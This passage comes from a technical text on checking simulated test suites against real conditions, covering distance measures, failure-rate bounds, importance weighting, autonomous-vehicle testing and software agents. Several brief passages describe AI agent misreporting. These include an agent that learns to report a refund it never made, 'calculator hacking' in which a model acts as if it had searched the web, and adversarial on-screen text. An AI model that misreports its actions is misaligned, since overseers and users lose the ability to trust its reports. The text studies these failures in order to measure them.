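For continuous variables, comparing bins by total variation distance also ignores how far apart the bins are. Suppose a pedestrian always passes the robot at a distance of 1.0 metre on the street, but at 1.1 metres in one suite and at 5 metres in another. With bins 10 centimetres wide, both suites are at a total variation distance of 1 from the street, although the first is nearly right.

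The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the values are. If the two distributions were piles of earth, it would be the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. The distances for the two suites are 0.1 and 4 metres. The Wasserstein distance needs no bins, and it can compare whole scenarios with many variables at once.

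De Gelder and colleagues used it to test a scenario generator. Their 63 hours of recordings came from 20 people driving the same route and included 1,150 cases of a car ahead slowing down. They described each case with 53 numbers: 50 accelerations of the car ahead, its starting speed, the initial time gap and the duration. They then compressed these numbers mathematically into a few parameters, and the generator drew new parameter values from a smoothed distribution of the recorded values.

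A generator that simply copied its recordings would score very well against those same recordings. To prevent this, they set aside a fifth of the data and added a penalty:

M = W(test, generated) + β × [W(test, generated) − W(training, generated)]

Here W is the Wasserstein distance and β, the weight of the penalty, was 0.25. The penalty raises M when the generated scenarios lie much closer to the training recordings than to the test recordings, because the generator has then copied too closely. Replaying the training data gave an M of about 0.97. A generator with four parameters gave about 0.84, although its distance from the test data, without the penalty, was about the same. The difference in M therefore came from the penalty, which rewards variety that the recordings alone did not have.

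These values are useful for choosing between generators but mean little by themselves. The distance combines seconds, speeds and accelerations, so it depends on how they are weighted against each other. De Gelder and colleagues scaled each number by its spread and gave the whole acceleration curve the same weight as the duration. A different choice could change which of two generators ranks higher. The test data also came from the same drivers and route as the training data, so a low distance can't show that the scenarios resemble traffic elsewhere.

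### Where "good" comes from

A rating such as "good" is a convention. For measures like V, the tutorial site Real Statistics gives the usual reading of 0.1 as a small effect, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large. These cut-offs come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen's advice to behavioural scientists who wanted to know whether an effect was worth attention. Stefani and colleagues divided his scale more finely and took their limits for the KL divergence from common interpretations in other statistical work. They say that neither set is a regulatory limit.

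The two sets of thresholds are also inconsistent with each other. By the V²/2 rule, a KL divergence of 0.05, the upper limit for "excellent", corresponds to a V of about 0.32, which is rated "poor". For example, the suite that treated road, weather and time of day as independent has a KL divergence of 0.051 over the eight combinations, which is "good" and just past the limit for "excellent", but its V is 0.33, which is "poor". For small differences, requiring a good rating on both measures is therefore the same as requiring one on V alone.

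More importantly, no fixed limit on these distances can distinguish a harmless mismatch from a dangerous one. Suppose two suites for the delivery robot each have a total variation distance of 0.001. One has slightly too many clear pavements and too few obstacles, and the other is the matched suite without reversing cars. The first error hardly matters, but the second leaves the robot untrained for its most dangerous condition. With the usual floor for empty bins, the second suite still counts as excellent on both the KL divergence and V. Only the separate rule that every bin must contain data would catch the omission, and a single scenario with a reversing car would satisfy that rule.

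Stefani and colleagues want future limits to be stricter for variables that matter more to safety, and consider this necessary before their method can be used in certification. Stricter limits would help where the danger extends across a whole variable, such as altitude. But the robot's danger comes from a single value of one variable, and a limit on the whole distribution would have to be extremely tight to ensure that this value is adequately represented. Engineers would do better to set a minimum number of scenarios for each dangerous condition and to use the error they can accept in the failure rate to calculate the permitted distance.

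## Estimating real-world failure rates from simulated results

To turn an acceptable error in the failure rate into a permitted distance, engineers need a formula that connects the two. Let pᵢ be the share of category i on the street and qᵢ its share in the test suite, as before. Let fᵢ be the chance that the robot fails in that category on the street, and gᵢ the chance that it fails there in the simulator. The real failure rate is R = Σ pᵢfᵢ and the simulated one is S = Σ qᵢgᵢ. Their difference splits into two parts:

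R − S = Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ) + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)gᵢ

The sum with fᵢ − gᵢ is the sim-to-real gap within categories, averaged over street conditions. The sum with pᵢ − qᵢ comes from the wrong mix of categories. Every gᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so the wrong mix does most harm when the robot always fails in the categories that are too rare in the suite and never fails in the others. The sum then equals the total variation distance, which gives the bound

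|R − S| ≤ D_TV + Σ pᵢ|fᵢ − gᵢ|.

If failure depends only on the listed category, the gap between fᵢ and gᵢ comes from the simulator alone. Otherwise, the gap can also arise because the suite's scenarios within a category don't represent the real ones. For example, if failure also depends on street width, and all the simulated crossings are on narrow streets while half the real ones are on wide streets, fᵢ and gᵢ will differ even in a perfect simulator.

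A total variation distance of 0.05 therefore allows an error of up to five percentage points in the estimated failure rate, even if the simulator is perfect. If the limit is one failure in a million trips, that error is 50,000 times the limit. Engineers also could not measure a distance small enough to help. In the previous section's example with 100 bins, chance alone produced a distance of 0.12 for a sample of 1,000. That distance shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to one in a million would take about 16 trillion recorded trips.

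The bound is pessimistic, because few robots fail every time in one category and never in another. A tighter bound on the error from the mix is D_TV times the difference between the highest and lowest simulated failure rates of any category. The matched suite from the first section has a distance of 0.001, and the worst category, reversing cars, has a 20% failure rate, so the error is at most 0.02 percentage points, which is also the actual error (0.101% against 0.081%). But that suite has no reversing cars, so engineers would know the 20% rate only if they had tested the robot with them separately.

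### Reweighting the results

When engineers know the categories and their real frequencies, they can correct for the mix by weighting each category's failure rate by its real frequency. Suppose a vehicle operates in clear weather 99% of the time, with a failure rate of 0.001, and in fog 1% of the time, with a failure rate of 0.05. Its real failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00149. A test suite split equally between clear weather and fog would give 0.0255, about 17 times the real rate. This example assumes that the simulator is accurate, so the mix is the only source of error.

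The correction gives each run a weight, w = p / q, the real share of its category divided by its share in the suite. With 10,000 runs and the expected number of failures, it works out like this:

| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the even suite | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures | 5 | 250 |
| Weight | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 |
| Weighted failures | 9.9 | 5.0 |

The weighted failures add up to 14.9, and 14.9 / 10,000 is 0.00149. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and write the estimator as

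R̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xⱼ)Yⱼ,

where xⱼ is the scenario of run j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. For independent runs its variance is

Var(R̂) = (1/n) × (Σ pᵢ²fᵢ/qᵢ − R²).

Adding more fog to the suite can make the estimate more or less precise. With 10,000 runs at natural frequencies, the standard error is 0.039 percentage points. It rises to 0.044 points with the even suite, because two-thirds of real failures happen in clear weather and the suite halves the number of clear runs. The standard error is lowest, at 0.034 points, when about 6.7% of runs are in fog. The ideal share of runs for a category is proportional to pᵢ√fᵢ, where pᵢ is its real-world frequency and fᵢ is its failure rate, so choosing it well requires a rough idea of the failure rates the test is meant to measure.

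Weighting can't correct for a condition missing from the suite, such as the reversing cars. If the suite includes only clear weather, every run has a weight of 0.99 and the estimate is 0.00099, which is a third too low, and the results would not show that fog was missing.

A condition that is almost absent from the suite causes a subtler problem. Suppose fog makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, so each foggy run has a weight of 100. In about 95% of tests with 10,000 runs, no foggy run fails and the estimate is close to 0.00099. In most of the other tests, one foggy run fails and the estimate jumps to about 0.011. The estimator is unbiased, because its average over many tests is still the true rate of 0.00149, but the engineers run only one test, and the variance they calculate from it will usually look small too. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026)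 proposes an estimator with an error guarantee for a finite number of runs, which addresses this weakness but can't help with a condition the suite leaves out entirely.

### Accelerated testing of vehicles

Testers can apply the same weighting to each decision by the surrounding traffic, which lets them test a vehicle in traffic far more dangerous than normal. The best-known demonstration is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), which trained simulated drivers to attack the vehicle under test.

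Most of the traffic in their simulator behaves as recorded drivers do, but at selected moments one nearby car may make a dangerous move, with a probability that a neural network has learned. Suppose real drivers cut in at such a moment once in 10,000 times, and the test makes the car cut in half the time. If the car cuts in, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The weight is multiplied by the corresponding ratio for every moment in the run. With many interfering cars, the weights would vary so much that the estimate would be useless, and the test avoids this by keeping dangerous moves sparse.

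Ordinary reinforcement learning could not train such attackers because hardly any moments in normal traffic are close to a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the harmless moments from the training data and joined the rest together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the steps, and training succeeded where it had previously got stuck.

Estimating the crash rate in normal traffic to within 30% at 90% confidence takes enough tests to produce about 30 crashes. The simplest test had one crash in 6.3 million runs.

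| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in accelerated traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For the last two rows, a real Lincoln drove on an otherwise empty track while its software received the positions of virtual cars. The natural figures in these rows are calculated, because nobody could drive 25 million laps. The accelerated figures should also be read with some caution, because an interval calculated from 156 runs does not account for any type of crash that did not occur in them.

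In the simplest test, 0.32% of accelerated runs ended in a crash, compared with 0.000016% in simulated natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test. This is strong evidence that the weighting works, but only between one simulation and another. Feng and colleagues call the accelerated test "unbiased" because its expected result is the same as that of their simulated natural traffic. If real drivers behave differently from the simulated ones, the resulting error remains as part of the sim-to-real gap. The tests also varied only the road layout and the moving objects, which are two of the six layers in a common description of driving scenarios, and did not vary the weather.

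An unbiased formula can easily give a wrong answer. In one of the researchers' failed attempts, the attackers learned from data they had generated under their own current policy, and the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate.

Several of the same researchers developed the method into a test that an independent body could run without access to a company's software. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make the simulated natural traffic crash as real traffic does. They give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They compare the simulated frequency of each crash type with accident statistics, then scale the chance of each kind of human error up or down by a factor between 0.5 and 2. They repeat the simulation and adjustment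 because crash rates change in proportion to error rates only when the changes are small.

Matching the crash types makes the traffic more credible, but it doesn't show that each driver behaves realistically, because different errors can produce the same crash statistics. The paper describes the attacker's behaviour as a weighted average of natural driving and critical moves, but its printed formula contains only the critical moves. This omission matters for the missing-condition problem because, without the natural-driving term, the test would give zero probability to any manoeuvre its model rates as harmless. It would then miss every crash that follows from such a manoeuvre, so the formula needs to include that term.

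*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes another common fault. Real drivers usually notice the danger and brake or swerve before a collision, but simulated drivers often don't, which makes simulated crashes more aggressive than real ones. The paper's system, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

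*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two related search methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random simulation found none. Engineers can repair such failures as soon as they find them, but to estimate a failure rate from them, they also need to know how likely each scenario was in the search and how likely it is on the road.

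### Zero failures and the mileage argument

Real trials avoid the simulator's errors but take much longer. The earlier calculation for rare categories also gives a limit on the failure rate. After n independent trips without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate p satisfies

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If an agent completes 100 trips without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million requires about three million trips without a failure. If one trip in n fails, the bound rises from about 3 / n to about 4.7 / n.

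Small samples therefore prove little, even when every trial succeeds. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a lower limit of 83.2% for the success rate, so the robot could fail in about one trial in six. The formula above gives 86.1%. The limits differ because the survey uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so reports need to state which convention they use. According to the survey, such limits also do not establish robustness when conditions change.

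Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

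A fleet that does have fatal crashes would have to drive far more miles to establish its fatality rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the operator would have to observe 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. For the much more common injuries and ordinary crashes, they thought a few million miles could be enough if the fleet had none over that distance.

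### What ten years of driving added

When they wrote, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 82% fewer with an airbag deployment. At 170 million miles, Waymo had reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes.

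In three cities Waymo had no serious crashes at all, so the 3/n bound applies directly. Rates in the table are per million miles.

| City | Miles driven | Human rate | Serious crashes expected from humans | Upper limit for Waymo (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.35 |

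In Los Angeles, the clean record is strong evidence that Waymo's rate is below the human rate. In Austin, it is barely enough to support that conclusion, and with the two-sided convention the limit rises to 0.175, about the same as the human rate. In Atlanta, an average human driver would have had a 15% chance of the same clean record. A June update, based on fewer miles, put the expected number of serious crashes in Atlanta at 1.2, which raises that chance to 30%. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in each of these cities, so the percentage alone doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

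Waymo's total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their test requires no deaths over that distance. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a significant comparison. The total also combines miles from many versions of the software, and each new version starts with none. Most importantly, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 argument was about evidence gathered before release, whereas Waymo collected most of these miles while already running a taxi service.

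The comparison is also limited to cities without appreciable snow, and it leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven little. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to the parts of each city where its cars drive, but lacks the mileage data to adjust for time of day. It uses a national estimate of unreported crashes to correct the human rate for injury crashes, but doesn't correct the rates for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries. Human crashes probably go unreported more often than Waymo crashes, so leaving those rates uncorrected makes Waymo look worse relative to human drivers.

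These are the company's own figures, although the crash reports and mileage behind them are public. An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, also favoured Waymo. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* examined 736 crashes on public roads and judged 22% of them serious enough for a police report: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, a rate of roughly 1.3 per million miles. IIHS could not calculate rates for the others because only Waymo's mileage was available.

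### SureSim: using real trials to correct simulated ones

Few robot developers will collect a million trials of anything. Many test a policy on a real robot only 20 to 40 times. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, therefore combine a small number of real trials with a large number of simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, goes as follows:

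1. Draw a large number of real situations at random from the distribution in which the robot will work.
2. Build a simulated copy of each one, and run the policy in all the copies.
3. Choose n of the situations at random and run the policy there in reality too. This gives n pairs, each with a real score Y and a simulated score f.
4. Average the differences Y − f over the pairs. This average is the correction term, which the paper calls the rectifier.
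5. Add it to the average simulated score.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for the result.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 78% of 2,000 simulated situations that have no real counterpart. In 100 paired situations it succeeds 70 times in reality and 80 times in simulation. The correction is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10, and the corrected estimate is 0.78 − 0.10 = 0.68.

The estimate is lower than the 0.70 measured on the real robot because the simulated results suggest that the 100 paired situations were slightly easier than usual. The policy did better in the simulated copies of those situations (0.80) than in the other 2,000 (0.78).

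This example uses the two-stage version of SureSim. The main version averages the simulated scores of the paired and unpaired situations together, which hardly changes the estimate but usually gives a narrower interval.

The width of the interval depends on how often the two scores differ in individual situations. Suppose that of the 100 pairs, 68 succeed in both settings, 12 only in simulation, 2 only in reality and 18 in neither. The differences have a variance of 0.13, compared with 0.21 for the real scores. With a normal approximation, the 95% interval is 0.68 ± 0.07. The 100 real trials alone would give 0.70 ± 0.09, and engineers would need about 150 such trials to match the narrower interval.

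The normal approximation can be wrong for small samples, so SureSim uses a procedure by the statisticians Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. It works like a series of bets, made for each possible value of the true average, on whether the scores will come out above or below that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair and the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. The procedure discards every value for which the stake grows tenfold, and the remaining values form a 90% confidence interval. It requires known lower and upper limits on the scores, but no assumption about the shape of their distribution.

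### When simulation saves real trials

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. More than 2,100 further objects existed only in simulation. They tested two policies. The first had learned to pick up a single tomato, and they tested how well it handled the other objects. The second was π₀, a general-purpose robot model, which they trained further on seven objects. They scored each trial from 0, if the robot did not grasp the object, to 1, if it completed the task. Each row below uses 60 pairs.

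| Policy | Real score | Simulated score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

Simulation can help only if the differences between real and simulated scores have a smaller variance than the real scores. When the real and simulated scores have equal variance, this requires a correlation above 0.5. The simulator can have a constant error, because the correction removes it, but it needs to predict which individual situations will go wrong.

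For the tomato policy, the variances alone suggest that simulation could save nearly half the real trials. SureSim saves less, probably because its corrected scores can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1, which widens the interval. More simulation doesn't remove this limit. Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulated trials with π₀, and the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000.

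In the last row they left out the fourth starting position, the hardest one. The policy then succeeded almost every time, and the simulator could not predict the few remaining failures, so using it added noise. This is discouraging for safety work, because a system nearly ready for release also fails rarely.

Other researchers have since adopted or extended the approach. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the two-stage version with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones. In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, Chen and Weng (2026) combine simulators with confidence intervals that stay valid however often engineers check the results, so engineers can stop testing as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary interval loses its guarantee if engineers keep checking and stop at a favourable moment.

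### Why the real situations must come from the right distribution

SureSim's guarantee assumes that all the situations, paired and unpaired, are drawn independently from the distribution the robot will face in use. A company that runs its real trials when convenient breaks this assumption. Suppose the simulator in the earlier example overstates the robot's success by 10 points on dry days and by 30 points in rain, and that it rains on 30% of trips. If the engineers run all their real trials on dry days, the correction is −0.10 and the estimate is 0.68. The right correction is 0.7 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × (−0.30) = −0.16, which gives 0.62. More trials on dry days would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

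Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet the condition because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. They let their 120 objects stand for the real distribution and took the extra simulated objects from a public library, after removing those unlike anything in the real set. In simulation, π₀ averaged 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the library's. The method corrects for this difference as if it came from chance in choosing the paired objects, lowering the estimate from the real score of 0.825 to about 0.777. If the difference instead arose because the library's objects are harder to grasp, the correction introduces an error of nearly five points. The figures are averages over 100 random selections of 60 objects from the 120, so chance in any one selection can't explain the difference, but chance in which 120 objects the researchers collected might.

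The paired trials measure the simulator's error only for the mix of situations in which they take place. If that mix differs from the one in real operation, the total variation bound applies again, and the possible error is larger because a difference of two scores ranges from −1 to 1.

### Why a good average says little about rare harm

A safety limit requires a much more precise estimate than a comparison of robot policies does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, recommends about 100 real trials for reporting a single success rate, because the margin of error is then at most ten percentage points. Reducing that margin to a tenth of a point would take a million trials if the success rate were near 50%.

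Simulation does little to help estimate real failure rates when failures are rare. Suppose a delivery robot fails on 0.1% of real trips and also on 0.1% of simulated ones. Simulation reduces the number of real trials needed only if more than half of the failures occur on the same trips in both settings. A thousand real trips, each paired with a simulation of the same trip, would contain about one real failure, which is too few to tell whether this condition holds.

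Engineers can set a limit on the failure rate from a rare danger with fewer trials if they can stage it. Suppose an improved robot gets past 300 real cars reversing towards it on a test track without a failure. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate in that category is at most 1%. If cars reverse across the pavement on 0.1% of trips, they cause at most one failure per 100,000 trips. Supporting the same limit with ordinary deliveries would take 300,000 deliveries without a failure. The result depends on the staged cars behaving like those on ordinary trips, and on the 0.1% being accurate. If the true share is 0.5%, the limit is five times as high.

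This shortcut works only for rare conditions. Clear pavement makes up 70% of the robot's trips, so showing that it accounts for at most one failure per million trips would take about two million failure-free runs. The calculation still has to include ordinary conditions. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

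An average score also doesn't show what kind of failure occurred. In the robot-arm experiments, a trial in which the arm never grasps the object scores 0. If an arm working beside people struck someone on one trial in 10,000, that trial would score 0 too, and the average would hardly change. Engineers who ran 100 trials would have a 99% chance of never seeing the arm strike anyone.

Evaluators could instead measure harm directly, on a scale from 0 for no damage to 1 for a death. SureSim would work with this score because the score has known limits. But the interval for the tomato policy was 0.16 wide, and on the harm scale an interval that wide would mean an uncertainty equivalent to 0.16 deaths per trial.

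## Software agents trained in simulated computer environments

An agent that operates software can delete a customer's files or pay the same refund twice, so developers train it in a copy of the software. Many such agents run on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. The model reads the contents of a screen or the output of a program and writes the next action.

### How a software agent trains

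Suppose the delivery company wants an agent to handle refund requests. A training episode could go like this:

1. The training program loads a fresh copy of the order system, filled with invented customers and orders.
2. Another language model plays a customer and writes that a parcel never arrived.
3. The agent looks up the order, either by clicking on the page or by calling a tool, a function that another program makes available to it.
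4. The order system updates itself and returns a result, and the agent chooses its next action.
5. When the agent finishes or runs out of turns, an automatic grader scores the episode, and the score serves as the reward.

A programming agent's environment is a copy of a code repository, which holds a project's files. The agent edits the files, and the grader runs the project's tests. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym among the environments for training such agents.

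Luo and colleagues point out that in software, the transition function is the logic of an interface or the response of a tool. A copy of the real program behaves exactly as the program does, so it has no errors comparable to a wrong friction coefficient in a physics simulator. But developers can't copy a live search engine, a payment provider or the customers, so they have to imitate them.

Language models can do much of this imitation. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) provides one prompt for a model to respond as the user or the tool, and another for a model to grade the agent. The grader checks whether the agent understood the task, followed the rules and handled the tools' responses correctly. If the grader relies too much on the agent's account of what it did, the agent may learn to report a refund it never made.

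### What takes the place of weather and roads

The refund agent's operating environment needs a description just as the robot's did, with different variables:

| Variable | A condition that training might lack |
|---|---|
| Interface layout | An update moves the refund button into a menu |
| Permissions | The live system allows refunds of any amount, but the copy stops at £50 |
| Data | Two customers have the same name |
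| Tool errors | The payment service makes the payment, then reports a timeout |
| User intent | The customer received the parcel and is lying |
| Length of task | A manager asks for 200 refunds at once |

Tool errors can do more harm when an agent has broad permissions. For example, an agent that retries a payment after every timeout will pay twice if the first attempt went through, and without a spending limit the duplicate payment can be large.

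Task length matters because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. A suite of short tasks would therefore overstate how reliable the agent is on long ones.

### OpenApps

Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, measured how much an application's look and content affect an agent. They built a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. Text files set each app's colours, fonts and data, so researchers can generate thousands of versions. A copy needs less than 10 megabytes of memory, whereas a full copy of a website can need over 100 gigabytes.

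The grader checks the applications' complete state and gives a reward only if it matches the target. A grader that checked only for the requested change would also reward an agent that bought the right flight but also sent the card details to a stranger. Even checking the complete state can miss some harm, because an agent could read every private message before adding a to-do item and still leave the state exactly as requested.

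Ullrich and colleagues ran more than 10,000 trials with seven agents on 15 simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a list. They compared the default design with seven variants: a dark theme, black and white, a hard-to-read font, German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, and adversarial text, such as a banner stating that the task is complete. The table shows average success across all tasks for five of the agents.

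| Agent | Default | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 78% (default) | 84% (hard-to-read font) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (hard-to-read font) |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21% | 2% (German, adversarial text) | 29% (black and white) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2% (German) | 23% (misleading descriptions) |

The paper's best-known result is that Kimi-VL's success rate ranged from 63% to 4%. This excludes tasks that Kimi-VL didn't complete in any version; with them included, the range is 29% to 2%. Either way, its success rate fell by a factor of about 15. The two strongest agents varied much less. With as few as three runs per task, differences of a few points may be due to chance. All these agents are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

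A developer who tested UI-TARS only in the default design would have measured a 41% success rate and missed the lower rate in the dark theme. If 30% of users chose the dark theme and the rest kept the default, the success rate in actual use would be about 30%.

Changing one setting at a time could also mislead the developer, because it misses failures that occur only when two settings change together. Pairwise coverage is meant to catch these failures. In a separate comparison of screen resolutions, UI-TARS succeeded in 63% of runs with the default design on a 1280 × 720 screen. A larger screen of 1920 × 1080 raised this to 69%, and a dark theme on the smaller screen lowered it only to 61%. With both the larger screen and the dark theme, it succeeded in 6% of runs.

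Ullrich and colleagues chose their variants to reveal weaknesses and gave each equal attention. Estimating how often agents would succeed for real users would require knowing what share of users encounter each variant and testing agents on tasks as long as the ones those users set.

### Environments simulated by language models

Developers can have a language model predict an application's responses instead of copying the application. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a world model for software, trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with command lines, search engines, phones and other software. The model works from a description of the system and generates text, whereas a driving world model generates images.

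Qwen-AgentWorld's developers compared simulators' predictions with real outputs on 2,170 examples. File contents and calculations had to match exactly, while a process number only had to be plausible. A judge model scored each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The largest Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored 68.5 on programming tools but only 37.8 on search, where accurate predictions would require information about what is on the web. Three judge models gave systematically different absolute scores but ranked the simulators almost identically.

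Training in these simulations can nevertheless improve performance with real tools. In the table, "controlled" means the developers also gave the simulator instructions for each task, such as which errors to inject, which results to withhold and what state the task should end in.

| Test with real software | Before training | After uncontrolled simulation | After controlled simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
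| Tool Decathlon (32 applications) | 32.4% | 31.5% | 36.1% |
| MCPMark (127 tasks) | 21.5% | 24.6% | 33.8% |

On MCPMark, the uncontrolled simulation added about four completed tasks and the controlled one about 16, though tasks involving GitHub and browser control showed no gain. The developers attribute the weak results of uncontrolled simulation to the simulator having too little information to answer faithfully. That is plausible, but the instructions also made the tasks harder in useful ways, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

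For search, the simulator generated fictional worlds so that the agent could not answer from memory or mistake an invented fact for a real one. Training in these worlds raised an agent's F1 score, which counts both errors and omissions, from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the real web. An agent trained on a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same 60 training steps.

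The simulator was designed to leave answers out of its search summaries, so the agent trained in it learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. The agent trained on the real search engine learned that summaries often contained enough information, and its average fell to 1.5. Like over-representing reversing cars, over-representing unhelpful summaries made the agent more cautious, and here the extra caution improved the results but required more page requests. These are the developers' own results, and 60 steps are too few to show which method would eventually perform better.

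### Comparing training tasks with real usage

Companies that sell software agents have a large record of what people ask for, which most robot builders lack. The refund agent's developer could draw a random sample of logs, remove personal details, sort the requests into categories, and compare each category's share of the sample with its share of the training tasks. The distance measures for scenario suites can be used here unchanged.

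The share of long jobs depends on whether we count conversations or refunds, just as rain takes up a different share of hours than of trips. If 90% of conversations ask for one refund and 10% ask for 50, that 10% accounts for 85% of all refunds. Privacy filtering can also remove a condition that matters. For example, if the filter replaces every name with a random one, the sample no longer includes customers who share a name.

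Developers can go further and replay old conversations with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI in 2026, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026:

1. They sampled user messages at random from an earlier model's conversations, and kept everything up to each message.
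2. The new model wrote the next response.
3. An automated audit searched the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Grader models counted 20 known kinds, such as lying about tool use, to forecast how often each would occur after release.
5. After the release, the same graders measured the real rates.

The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, although their average score was slightly worse.

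Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This removed any change in what people asked, so any remaining difference from real use had to come from the replay system. These two sources of error correspond to the wrong mix of conditions and the sim-to-real gap described earlier. The replay system caused most of the largest errors, and without its faults the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

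Outsiders have no access to these logs, but they can use old public data for a rough independent check. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

### What past usage leaves out

The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The forecasts therefore apply to the remaining conversations, and a company using ChatGPT to process contracts can't assume they apply to its work.

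People also use an agent in new ways when it gains new capabilities. If the old refund agent couldn't read photographs, customers had no reason to send pictures of crushed parcels, so replaying its conversations won't show how the new agent handles a forged picture. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do.

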